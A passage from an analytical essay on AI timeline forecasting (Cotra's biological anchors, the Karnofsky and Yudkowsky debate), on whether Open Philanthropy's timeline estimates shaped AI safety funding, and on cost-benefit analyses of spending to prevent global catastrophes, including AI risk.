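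The forecast as a whole also began as a bound. Cotra reasoned that by the time one route to transformative AI becomes affordable, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. This would make her probabilities too low, and some of her technical advisers thought they were. But she also expected missing datasets, safety testing and regulation to cause delays, particularly in the first few years. For these reasons, she openly changed the bound into an estimate, calling the result a "rough central estimate". She admitted that she was weighing many considerations in her head that a more transparent analysis would have handled one at a time. The passage appears in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, by Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy.

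### Bounding without pinpointing

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky prefers to keep the forecast as a bound and agrees with most of the criticisms he had heard. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI by the brute-force training that the method assumes, or that computing power is the only obstacle. Unlike climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's method leaves out factors that will almost certainly affect when transformative AI arrives. Karnofsky therefore uses the method to decide which probabilities a reasonable person could hold.

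| Transformative AI by | His own probability | Lowest he could understand | Highest he could understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three | 90% |

The case for 2060 is that by then companies could afford training runs about as large as anyone can imagine needing, and would have had 40 years to remove the other obstacles. Under the same forecast, by 2100 they could afford as many computations as all animals in history have done.

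That second claim only just holds in Cotra's model. If the American economy grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, 1% of it in 2100 is about $2.2 trillion. The model's best possible price is 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, so the money buys about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. This is enough for the evolution anchor because, in the model, better algorithms also cut the requirement from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁶ FLOP.

Karnofsky's 50% probability of transformative AI by 2060 is deliberately low. He would be "mildly surprised" if it had not arrived by then, and on most subjects he would turn that feeling into a probability of 60 to 65%. He reduced it to 50% here because he thought that people making such a large claim carried a burden of proof. If his probability rises steadily from 10% in 2036 to 60 or 65% in 2060, it reaches 50% in 2054 or 2055. Anyone who quoted 2060 as his best guess was therefore using a date about five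 years later than his unadjusted estimate implies.

His stated purpose was to decide how seriously to take the idea that this could be the most important century in history. A bound suits that purpose because a chance of at least 10% within 15 years may be enough to justify starting to prepare, whether the true figure is 10% or 40%.

However, different arguments support the lower and upper ends of Karnofsky's ranges. The argument from affordable computing power limits how late transformative AI is likely to be and supports the lowest probabilities in the table, but it gives no reason to think AI won't come early. Karnofsky rejected probabilities above 50% for 2036 because every argument he had heard for such an early date depended on several uncertain things going right. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he accepts that the biological anchors offer no argument to change the mind of someone who expects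 AI soon for unrelated reasons.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the amount of computation used by a brain, or by evolution, is very weak evidence of how much a method that nobody has invented yet would need. The first successful system might not even have the properties that Cotra's parameters describe.

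Yudkowsky's evidence was partly historical. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the computing power of the brain to predict human-level AI for 2010 to 2020. He also described a forecaster who, around 2006, had counted the computations of evolution and got an enormous number. He expected people to look back on Cotra's estimate as they now look back on those two forecasts. He also cited Platt's Law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always place advanced AI about thirty years away. Cotra had done the same.

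Yudkowsky considered the reply that the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound. He answered that it does so only if the method would work given enough computing power, which he doubted. He guessed that a scaled-up version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would level off at something like GPT-4.

This objection challenges the bound's main premise. If current methods could never produce transformative AI at any scale, the date when people could afford 10³⁸ FLOP would put no limit on when it arrives. But Yudkowsky's other argument, that researchers will find a better method, doesn't threaten the bound. A method that needs less compute would bring the date forward, so the bound would still hold and only the median would be wrong. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

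Karnofsky replied that the report does not assume that today's methods will be the ones that succeed, though he thought that something not far from the GPT design, with decades of improvement, was a strong contender. Yudkowsky had called the premise tentative and probably false, but Karnofsky called a slightly modified version of it tentative and probably true. He also thought that Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 looked impressive, because if transformative AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, that forecast was far better than the common view that nothing of the kind was coming.

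### What went wrong with the date

Cotra was the first to revise the date, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), where she moved her median about ten years earlier, to 2040. Alexander writes that by February 2026 forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and a median in the 2050s no longer looked plausible.

He traces the error to the growth of effective compute. It had grown 10.7 times a year, with computing power growing 3.6 times and algorithms becoming 3.0 times as efficient, but he says Cotra assumed total growth of only 3.6 times. He attributes the same assumption to Tom Davidson, whose 2023 successor to her model let AI speed up AI research. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), a recalculation of Davidson's model, compares actual growth of about 12 times a year with an assumed 2.5. The 2.5 figure is closer to what Cotra's trends after 2025 imply.

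The table shows when growth at each of these rates would reach three of the anchors, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020. The calculation leaves out all limits on money, chips and electricity, so the later dates in the bottom row are too early.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Short horizon (10³¹) | Medium horizon (3 × 10³⁴) | Evolution (10⁴¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2040 | 2049 | 2065 |
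| 3.6 times | 2034 | 2041 | 2052 |
| 10.7 times | 2028 | 2031 | 2037 |

Raising the compute requirement by ten orders of magnitude delays the forecast date by 25 years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but by less than ten years if it grows 10.7-fold. The argument over whether to base the requirement on worms or brains therefore mattered less to the date than the growth rate, which had received much less attention.

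The forecast's largest error was in algorithmic progress. Alexander thinks Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than they would on a transformative task. She warned that she had done very little research on the question and that some readers would prefer to shorten the halving time instead.

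Cotra's adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale. It lowered the study's rate of improvement from 1.68 times a year, equivalent to halving every 16 months, to 1.3, while the actual rate was 3.0. The rest of the error came from the study itself, which measured a task on which, in Alexander's view, researchers had already made the easy gains. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten defended Cotra by saying that no other study of the subject existed. She had found one other, from 2013, but it was mostly about older kinds of software.

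Assuming a slower trend was a cautious way to avoid exaggerating how near AI was, but it made people who relied on the forecast more likely to prepare too late.

Faster growth explains only part of the revision. Alexander reports that the recalculated model gives a date of about 2030 and credits this to the corrected growth figures, but in *Takeoff speeds update* those figures alone move Davidson's date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest comes from cutting the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the work of AI research. With both changes the model gives late 2028. The 2030 figure is an average that includes slower and faster scenarios.

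### Why the early dates looked so unlikely

Cotra published optimistic and pessimistic versions of the forecast alongside her best guess. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the optimistic version put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 45%, and the pessimistic version put it at 2%. Even the optimistic version therefore gave less than even odds of transformative AI by 2036, six years after the recalculated date.

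Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had suggested a reason for the error before it was obvious. He argues, in a passage Alexander quotes, that the model is overconfident because it treats important inputs, including algorithmic progress, as fixed values. Suppose the requirement is the medium-horizon anchor, 11.5 orders of magnitude away. Growth of 2.5 times a year gets there in 29 years, and a model that allows only that rate assigns no probability to an earlier date. If there is a 20% chance that growth is tenfold a year instead, there is the same chance of arriving in less than 12 years. In Cotra's forecast, almost all the probability of an early date had to come from the anchors that required the least compute.

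People who changed the inputs got very different answers. Alexander tried several changes in 2022, most of them pessimistic, and the median moved to about 2065. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, recalls entering his own values at the time and getting about 2030. Sceptics take such results as evidence that people choose inputs to fit their existing beliefs, but Kokotajlo replies that working with the model changed his beliefs.

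### Was the method sound?

Alexander concluded that Cotra had the structure right and one or two inputs wrong. Critics thought this was too generous. They argued that counting the computation done by nematodes should have been a warning, because it has no bearing on how human intelligence evolved, and a process that produced such a number could not be trusted elsewhere. Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The critics compared this to excusing an economist's forecast because its best case, which depends on visiting aliens, balances its worst case, which depends on the Second Coming.

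They have a point, since two extremes cancelling is not evidence for the number in the middle, but there is some separate evidence for that number. The figure of 2 × 10³² FLOP in *Takeoff speeds update* assumes 2022 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the equivalent with 2020 algorithms is about 2 × 10³³, which is within a factor of 20 of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. This figure did not come from counting neurons. It depends on the guess about 2.5% of research work, so it is weak support, but it suggests that the estimate of computing power was much better than the estimate of the date.

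The critics also argued that Yudkowsky had been right to expect a new method. Since 2024, developers have made models more capable by letting them reason for longer before they answer, as well as by training larger ones. GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers this a change in the trend that is too small to count as a new paradigm. Either way, leaving out this source of progress made the forecasting model's dates too late.

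Newer forecasts have kept Cotra's structure but dropped the biological anchors. The model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, uses METR's time horizon measurements to estimate the effective compute needed to automate programming. The trend in algorithmic progress is still hard to estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a two- or threefold gain to one important design change, and reports a finding that five others together gave less than a 1.5-fold gain.

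### Whether the ceiling held

Transformative AI in Cotra's sense had not arrived by late 2026, so nobody can yet say for certain whether the ceiling holds, but the evidence since 2020 favours it. Yudkowsky doubted that existing methods would keep working at larger scales, and Alexander finds that the scaling trends have mostly held. Models have gone well past GPT-4, but with enough additions that Yudkowsky's guess about the unmodified design remains untested. If effective compute has grown 10.7 times a year, it would now be about 10²⁹ FLOP, a trillionth of the evolution anchor. If the recalculated date is roughly right, the ceiling was correct by a very wide margin.

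Karnofsky's ranges follow the same pattern. His lower limits, such as at least 10% by 2036, look safe, but his upper limits look too low, because a median of about 2030 implies a probability by 2036 above the 50% that he found hard to understand.

The report was therefore a good reason, in 2020, to reject the view that transformative AI was too remote to think about, but a poor guide to when preparations had to be finished. In any case, a planner who expected to lose nine times as much by being a year late as by being a year early should not have used the median. By the percentile rule, that planner needed the date by which transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving, which was 2031 in Cotra's forecast.

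## Whether the timeline estimates steered AI safety funding

Open Philanthropy, which employed Cotra when she made her forecast, grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. It gives away mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. AI safety was a tiny field when Open Philanthropy entered it. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of two AI safety institutes at about $1 million each. A large funder that planned around the wrong date could therefore have misdirected much of the field's work.

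Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argues that the timeline estimates did steer AI safety funding, and asks people who know better to correct him. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had sought funding from Open Philanthropy.

### The charge

Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement around it held two bad estimates. One was Cotra's median of about 30 years until advanced AI. The other was a roughly 5 to 10% chance of ruin, and he cites Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI as an example of the low end. He believes these estimates were "in control of funding" and that Open Philanthropy promoted them at the expense of estimates he considers saner. He recalls staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports were representative, and that MIRI's chances of a grant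 would depend on roughly those views.

He asked for counter-evidence showing either that someone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of ruin had real power over substantial funding before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, or that Open Philanthropy ever put its reputation behind such views. He would not count internal debate or forum posts by staff.

He would not count a conceded 10% chance by 2036 either, and thinks such concessions did harm. He compares them to a scene on a sinking ship. Some passengers are starting to listen to a man shouting about lifeboats when an expert in an expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will sink as early as next week.

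Cotra's median began as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI would arrive. If Open Philanthropy planned mainly for the 2050s because of that median, it mistakenly treated the bound as a best estimate. If it planned for the possibility of early arrival, it used the forecast much as Karnofsky said it should.

### The threshold of 2016

Open Philanthropy made AI a priority four years before Cotra's report. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave a chance of "at least 10%" that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. He called this his best guess and gave no upper figure. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would also give at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. He relied most on long discussions with three researchers who were also his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and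 Jacob Steinhardt.

Defenders of Open Philanthropy cite this statement as proof that short timelines drove its grants, which is a slightly broader claim than the statement supports. Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area even without the 10% estimate, but that he needed the estimate to rank AI as highly as he planned to. In 2016 a high rank meant senior staff time more than money. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey 2017), a talk by the programme officer for AI risk, confirms that AI risk was taking up a lot of senior staff time.

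Karnofsky also uses the bound as a multiplier in the companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that the stakes are high enough to justify the work even when discounted to reflect only a 10% chance that it matters within 20 years. Using the lower bound as an estimate is harmless here because a higher chance would only strengthen the case.

The same bound is much less useful for deciding how quickly to build the field, because a 10% chance over 20 years doesn't specify how much of that chance falls in the first five. Karnofsky planned to build up the field through steady, long-term support, which he admitted was slow, and he regarded 20 years as "urgent" by the standards of philanthropy. That plan might work well if AI arrived in 2035 but fail badly if it arrived in 2022.

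In 2021 Karnofsky still wrote "at least 10%" for 2036, although the window had shrunk from 20 years to 15. His actual estimate may have risen in the meantime, perhaps by a lot, but readers can't tell from an unchanged lower bound.

### What the insiders replied

Karnofsky replied in the LessWrong thread for *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He did not dispute the account of his timelines, and pointed to his 2021 essay as the best public record of them. The essay's median was 2060, even later than Cotra's, which fits Yudkowsky's memory that the leaders who dissented tended to have longer timelines. Karnofsky now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, and he acknowledges that his earlier view may count as a bad forecast.

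But he denies that it led to bad decisions. A chance of 10 to 50% by 2036 "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action", and it was already a bold bet compared with what most people assumed. While overseeing the AI work from 2016 to 2022, he spent much time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years.

Another long reply, apparently by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, gives his impression that most AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's two figures, because many staff thought those scenarios were easier to influence. He says that doing whatever is best if AI is over 30 years away and the risk is under 10% would have "massively changed" the grants. He also thinks most of the people making those grants put the risk of an AI takeover higher than Carlsmith did.

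A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, partly agreed with Yudkowsky. He said that if one had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy around 2020, a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin would be about right. But he thought the figures made little difference to grants for technical research, for the same reason that Shlegeris gave.

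In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, Karnofsky, who was in charge of the AI work, wrote publicly that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. That range is too wide to show much about which figure he used, if he used one at all.

Yudkowsky had included "Oxford EAs" in the charge, meaning people such as the philosopher William MacAskill. On the EA Forum copy of Yudkowsky's post, Toby Ord described an exercise he ran in 2017 with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people gave median dates for human-level AI of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle date is 2034, about 16 years before Cotra's. MacAskill added that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than her report did. Ord's exercise is good evidence about beliefs in Oxford, since he still has the curves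 that people drew, but it is not evidence about who controlled the money.

### Good predictions and good decisions

Karnofsky's main defence is the general claim that predicting a subject well is neither necessary nor sufficient for making good decisions about it. He compares a funder to a trader, who needs to know whether to buy a stock and how to hedge the position, but works much less on forecasting the full range of future prices. Forecasting takes effort, so Karnofsky tries to do only as much as a good decision requires.

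How far this defence goes depends on the decision, and a small model shows why. Suppose a funder divides a budget between work that helps only if AI arrives by 2036 and work that helps only if it arrives later. Each doubling of the money for one kind of work adds a fixed amount of good, but that amount is larger for the early work by some factor, because early scenarios are easier to influence. If the chance of arrival by 2036 is *p* and the factor is *L*, the best share for early work is

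*pL*/(*pL* + 1 − *p*).

The values of *L* in the table are invented.

| Chance of AI by 2036 | Best share for early work if *L* is 5 | Best share if *L* is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 69% |
| 25% | 63% | 87% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% |

A median in the 2050s is compatible with the first two rows, and in both the funder should still spend a good deal on preparing for early arrival. A late median therefore does not prove that the funder neglected early arrival, and Karnofsky is right that "at least 10%" was enough to justify starting.

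His forecast was not enough to set the amount. If early scenarios are 5 times easier to influence, his range of 10 to 50% allows spending anything from about a third to five-sixths of the budget on them. A funder who used 10% when the true probability was 50% would do as much good as one who divided the money perfectly but had 38% less of it. If early scenarios are 20 times easier to influence, that loss falls to 20%. The forecast therefore mattered less if early scenarios are much easier to influence, as the defenders argued, but none of them estimated how much easier.

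By planning for three, five and ten years, a funder can find good projects for each case, but it still needs probabilities to decide how much money each case should get. Karnofsky answers that other choices mattered more. Many of the people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and some wanted Open Philanthropy to give money away as fast as it could. He would not want more of that attitude even if AI were a year away. Karnofsky is judging his own decisions, but he does identify an error that a better forecast would not have prevented.

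### What a hedged number does to other people

In the LessWrong thread, Yudkowsky answered that a funder's estimates do damage even when its grants allow for AI arriving early, because applicants hear what the funder mostly believes. If it thinks AI is many years off and unlikely to kill everyone, but will pay for some papers just in case, it gets papers that he considers worse than nothing. Shlegeris replied that the funder was also among the main ones preparing for an AI catastrophe to come early. He then asked whether the facts about grants were beside the point. The question is fair, because Yudkowsky had first asked who controlled the funding, and his answer moved to what the funding produced.

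The former Berkeley researcher said he once asked someone from Open Philanthropy what they believed on some question and was frustrated when the person declined to say, so that grantees wouldn't tailor their work to the funder's opinions. He acknowledged that researchers may have conformed anyway, and that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy's views, which he attributed more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money.

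Yudkowsky's own example was a forecast. He claimed that superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) had given a funder a 1% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and he suspected that they were telling it what it wanted to hear. Another participant looked up the tournament he thought Yudkowsky meant and found a figure of at least 5%. He also pointed out that the superforecasters were far more sceptical than Open Philanthropy. In 2022 they expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, whereas Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025. Forecasters trying to please the funder by agreeing with it would have predicted higher costs.

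Yudkowsky replied that Open Philanthropy really wanted disagreement in the direction of longer timelines and lower risk. As evidence, he said that all the prize money in a contest for critiques of its views went to entries of that kind. The other participant said one could as easily argue that a timid funder would want forecasters more extreme than itself, so that it would look moderate. If hidden incentives could explain either result, the result that occurred is little evidence for them. Yudkowsky conceded that the superforecasters might simply have been worse than Open Philanthropy at forecasting AI.

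Whether "10% by 2036" calms or alarms people depends on what they believed before. It was alarming to someone who shared the superforecasters' outlook, but it may well have reassured someone whom Yudkowsky had already half persuaded.

As a remedy, *AI risk timelines*, a post from January 2026, proposes using the year by which the chance reaches 10% as both the headline and the deadline. The same forecast from Cotra would then have been known for 2031 instead of 2052. That would probably have answered much of Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity, but not his objection to the method.

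### Recollections, records and what could settle it

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from people's memories, including Yudkowsky's of conversations with staff and those of the staff and their associates about their own motives. Another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared attracting people to AI who would not care about the danger. If this account is right, there was more concern about short timelines in private than in public. That would support Open Philanthropy's defense against the charge about funding, but it would also strengthen the charge about publicity.

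The dated documents are more reliable, and they support the defenders' account of the decision to start. The 2016 essays gave a reason for acting on a 10% chance, and they appeared far too early to have been written as an excuse. Tom Davidson's later model implied shorter timelines than Cotra's. It came out two months after ChatGPT, but an engineer who worked on it said the basic version existed by December 2021. So Open Philanthropy was funding research that pointed to earlier dates, although it had not published this model by Yudkowsky's cut-off.

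Grant records are hard to use as evidence of whether timelines steered funding. One participant searched them for a forecasting project of Steinhardt's, found nothing, and concluded that Open Philanthropy had not paid for it. Steinhardt replied that it had, and guessed that the money went directly to the forecasting company. Even a complete list would show amounts but not reasons. Someone noted that Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI could reflect long timelines, short timelines or something unrelated to either. Another commenter said that Open Philanthropy, in its write-up of its MIRI grant, gave a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million and explained that it chose the lowest figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. If so, concern about reputation limited the grant, regardless of anyone's timelines.

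Nobody in the dispute produced a breakdown of grants by assumed AI arrival date. Such a breakdown would test Shlegeris's claim that most of the money went to early scenarios. Records of rejected applications would be even more useful, because a list of successful grants cannot show whether staff turned people away for expecting AI too soon. The notes from Karnofsky's three-, five- and ten-year exercises would show whether those exercises changed any budgets. Cotra's 2022 revision offers another test. If her median estimate controlled funding, funding should have shifted when she moved the median ten years earlier, but ChatGPT appeared the same year and would have shifted funding anyway.

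On current evidence, the 30-year median does not seem to have decided what Open Philanthropy funded. But staff may have known that 10% was a lower bound and still budgeted for early arrival as if its probability were exactly 10%.

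## Minimum-harm estimates in cost-benefit analyses of AI catastrophe

A government usually has to show that a programme's benefits exceed its costs, whereas a foundation can spend on its staff's judgement. Arguments for preventing human extinction often rely on the value of future generations, which many voters would pay little to protect. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley try to justify government spending on prevention without relying on that value. They use low figures for the benefits and high figures for the costs, and still get a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.6. The ratio is therefore a lower bound, but at least one expert reader treated it as an estimate.

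### From a tenth of a percentage point to $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and propose a package of measures for the US government, including prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. For the second figure to hold, they explain, the package would have to prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand possible worlds that fit the present evidence.

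The world's population will stay below 9 billion for the decade, so a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of it. If Americans face the same odds as everyone else, the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. There are 330 million Americans, and the calculation values each life saved at $7 million:

0.00055 × 330 million × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

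The final step discounts the benefit at 7% a year for ten years, as if the government paid the whole cost at the start and got the whole benefit at the end. Dividing the discounted benefit of $646 billion by the cost of $400 billion gives the ratio of 1.6.

Most of these choices lower the benefit-cost ratio. The listed costs add up to $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. They leave out deaths abroad and all catastrophes that kill fewer than 5 billion people. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the benefit would be 1.8 times as large. They also calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. That share is worth $517 billion, so the package's benefits exceed its costs even for a voter who doesn't care about anyone born later.

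The $7 million is a value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies mostly infer this value from the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million was the bottom of its range.

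The result would change if a year of healthy life were valued much lower. American health researchers often cite a threshold of $50,000 for each additional year, a figure Shulman and Thornley consider out of date. They find that at $100,000 a year the benefit is $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000 the benefit would be half that, and the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test if the other cautious inputs stayed the same.

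### Replacing the cautious inputs

Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate than 0.1, and using it raises the ratio to "over 5". When they also use the Department of Transportation's main value of life and a 3% discount rate, the ratio is over 20. The table shows the changes one at a time.

| Inputs | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| First calculation | 1.6 |
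| Risk cut of 0.5 points instead of 0.1 | about 8 |
| Also $11.8 million a life instead of $7 million | about 14 |
| Also a 3% discount rate instead of 7% | about 20 |

The largest change comes from the size of the risk cut, which rests entirely on Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, so a cut of 0.5 percentage points would remove more than a quarter of it. That is a lot to expect from the package, since they acknowledge that experts dispute its effects on nuclear risk. A cut of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth. The ratio of 20 still uses some cautious inputs, including the five-ninths and the $400 billion, so it mixes bounds with best guesses.

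### Ord's objection

The version of the chapter posted on the EA Forum in 2023 did not yet include the higher ratios. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* supplied its main risk estimates, was sympathetic but doubted that the numbers would lead to much funding. He argued that governments should judge each part of a package by what it adds, and that parts usually differ in value. Since the package's average "only just meets the bar", he wrote, the less effective parts would probably fall below it. A government following the analysis would then fund a smaller, perhaps much smaller, package.

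Thornley agreed that this was an important point, but replied that the calculation used "very conservative assumptions", which he listed. He thought each measure in the package would plausibly pass with more reasonable inputs. Ord answered that, in that case, later versions should go straight to the more precise figures. Thornley added a paragraph to the post giving a higher ratio.

Ord was right that a good average doesn't show that every part is worth buying (see the earlier section on marginal benefits). The chapter also contains a reason to expect later measures to do less. If one measure halves the chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and another halves the chance that a spreading pathogen is catastrophic, whichever comes second prevents only half as much as it would alone.

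But Ord's conclusion depended on treating 1.6 as the average, when Thornley had offered it as a minimum. If the average is 1.6, a measure fails when it is less than about 60% as cost-effective as the whole package. If the average is 20, that threshold drops to 5%. If benefits grow with the square root of spending, the last dollar achieves half as much as the average dollar, which is 80 cents of benefit in the first case and $10 in the second. Thornley therefore had a good answer to the claim that the marginal measures would probably fail.

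The cautious inputs were meant to make the case harder to reject, but to Ord they made the package look barely worth buying. This is a drawback of arguing from a bound without also giving the best estimate.

Ord also noted that the argument is weaker for smaller countries. Britain has a fifth as many people to protect, and he put its official value of a life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the benefits would be about 25 times smaller. Even a benefit-cost ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8 if the cost stayed the same. A British package would cost less, because much of the $400 billion pays for American programmes. Thornley suggested that countries could share the costs, but Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach.

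Both men accepted that the speculative probabilities were a problem. Thornley suggested pointing out that a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Strictly, that is true of a median, but a cost-benefit analysis needs an expected value.

Another commenter, DannyBressler, who had published research on deaths caused by carbon emissions, thought the 7% discount rate was far too high because it includes a reward for bearing risk as well as for waiting. The government's 2023 draft guidance on cost-benefit analysis implied a rate of 1.7%. Using that rate alone would raise the first ratio from 1.6 to 2.7. He also warned that officials and courts might reject the probabilities as too speculative, and recommended break-even analysis. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the package breaks even if it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

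### How an estimate became "at least 17%"

The chapter also contains the opposite conversion, from a best estimate to a bound. For the next hundred years, Ord had estimated a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. (An existential catastrophe is one that permanently destroys humanity's potential.) Treating the three as independent gives

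1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

Shulman and Thornley report the total risk as "at least" 17%. They explain that Ord's figure for pandemics leaves out any pandemic that kills 5 billion people but from which humanity eventually recovers. If the other figures are right, this omission makes the total too low.

However, some of the other figures may be too high. The calculation assumes that every full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, but Shulman expects a milder nuclear winter than the studies he and his coauthor cite. The two put the risk of such a war at around 3%, and using their figure instead of Ord's reduces the total to 15%. An AI takeover might also destroy humanity's potential without killing 5 billion people. Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. So 17% may be a fair estimate, but the argument does not show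 that it is a minimum.

Shulman and Thornley then convert the 17% into a risk of 1.85% per decade, and into a risk of "at least" 1.03% that a given American will die in a catastrophe. They adjust this slightly for people who will die of other causes first and give the result as "about" 1%, or ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They have therefore turned Ord's estimate into a bound and then back into an estimate.

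None of this affects the $646 billion, which depends on how much the package cuts the risk, not on the initial risk. The 17% matters because a cut of that size is more believable when the initial risk is high. Removing 0.1 percentage points from a risk of 1.85% sounds feasible, but if the true risk were 0.2%, the package would have to remove half of it.

### The AI share of the package

Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3% of the total costs they list. They allow up to another $10 billion for nuclear measures. Nearly all of the remaining $300 billion is for preventing pandemics.

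The ratio for the whole package is therefore almost useless for judging the AI spending. If the AI research achieved nothing, the other measures could still produce the full 0.1-point cut at slightly lower cost, and the ratio would hardly change. The pandemic measures can also pass a cost-benefit test without counting any catastrophe on the scale of 5 billion deaths. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. That exceeds the roughly $30 billion a year that the pandemic measures cost, which is most of the package's spending, but it does not support the AI part.

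A separate calculation for AI is easy to make. With the same cautious inputs, $10 billion of AI research breaks even if it cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or about one in 65,000. The $646 billion total does not settle whether a reduction of that size is plausible. Anyone who accepts Ord's estimate that AI accounts for more than half of the total risk will probably think it is, but a sceptic who puts the risk from AI below one in 65,000 will not.

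### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers AI alone and tries to calculate the best amount to spend. A comparison with Covid-19 encouraged him. Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think advanced AI is at least as dangerous. Jones grants that the 4% may not have been the right amount.

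In his model, a typical person has income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of a period of *T* years, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(*x*), or does not. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*,

where *u* is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life and β discounts it for the delay. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

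*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. Regulators value an American life at about $10 million, and average consumption is $56,000 a year, so *v* is about 180.

Jones multiplies three values he calls "lower bounds" (0.01 for η, 1% for the risk and 180 for *v*) to get 1.8%, and concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP is probably optimal. But he introduced the 1% risk as "a reasonable benchmark", and his simulations draw the risk uniformly from between 0 and 2%, so half of the draws fall below 1%. Since the 1% is a central guess, the calculation does not establish that optimal spending is at least 1.8% of GDP.

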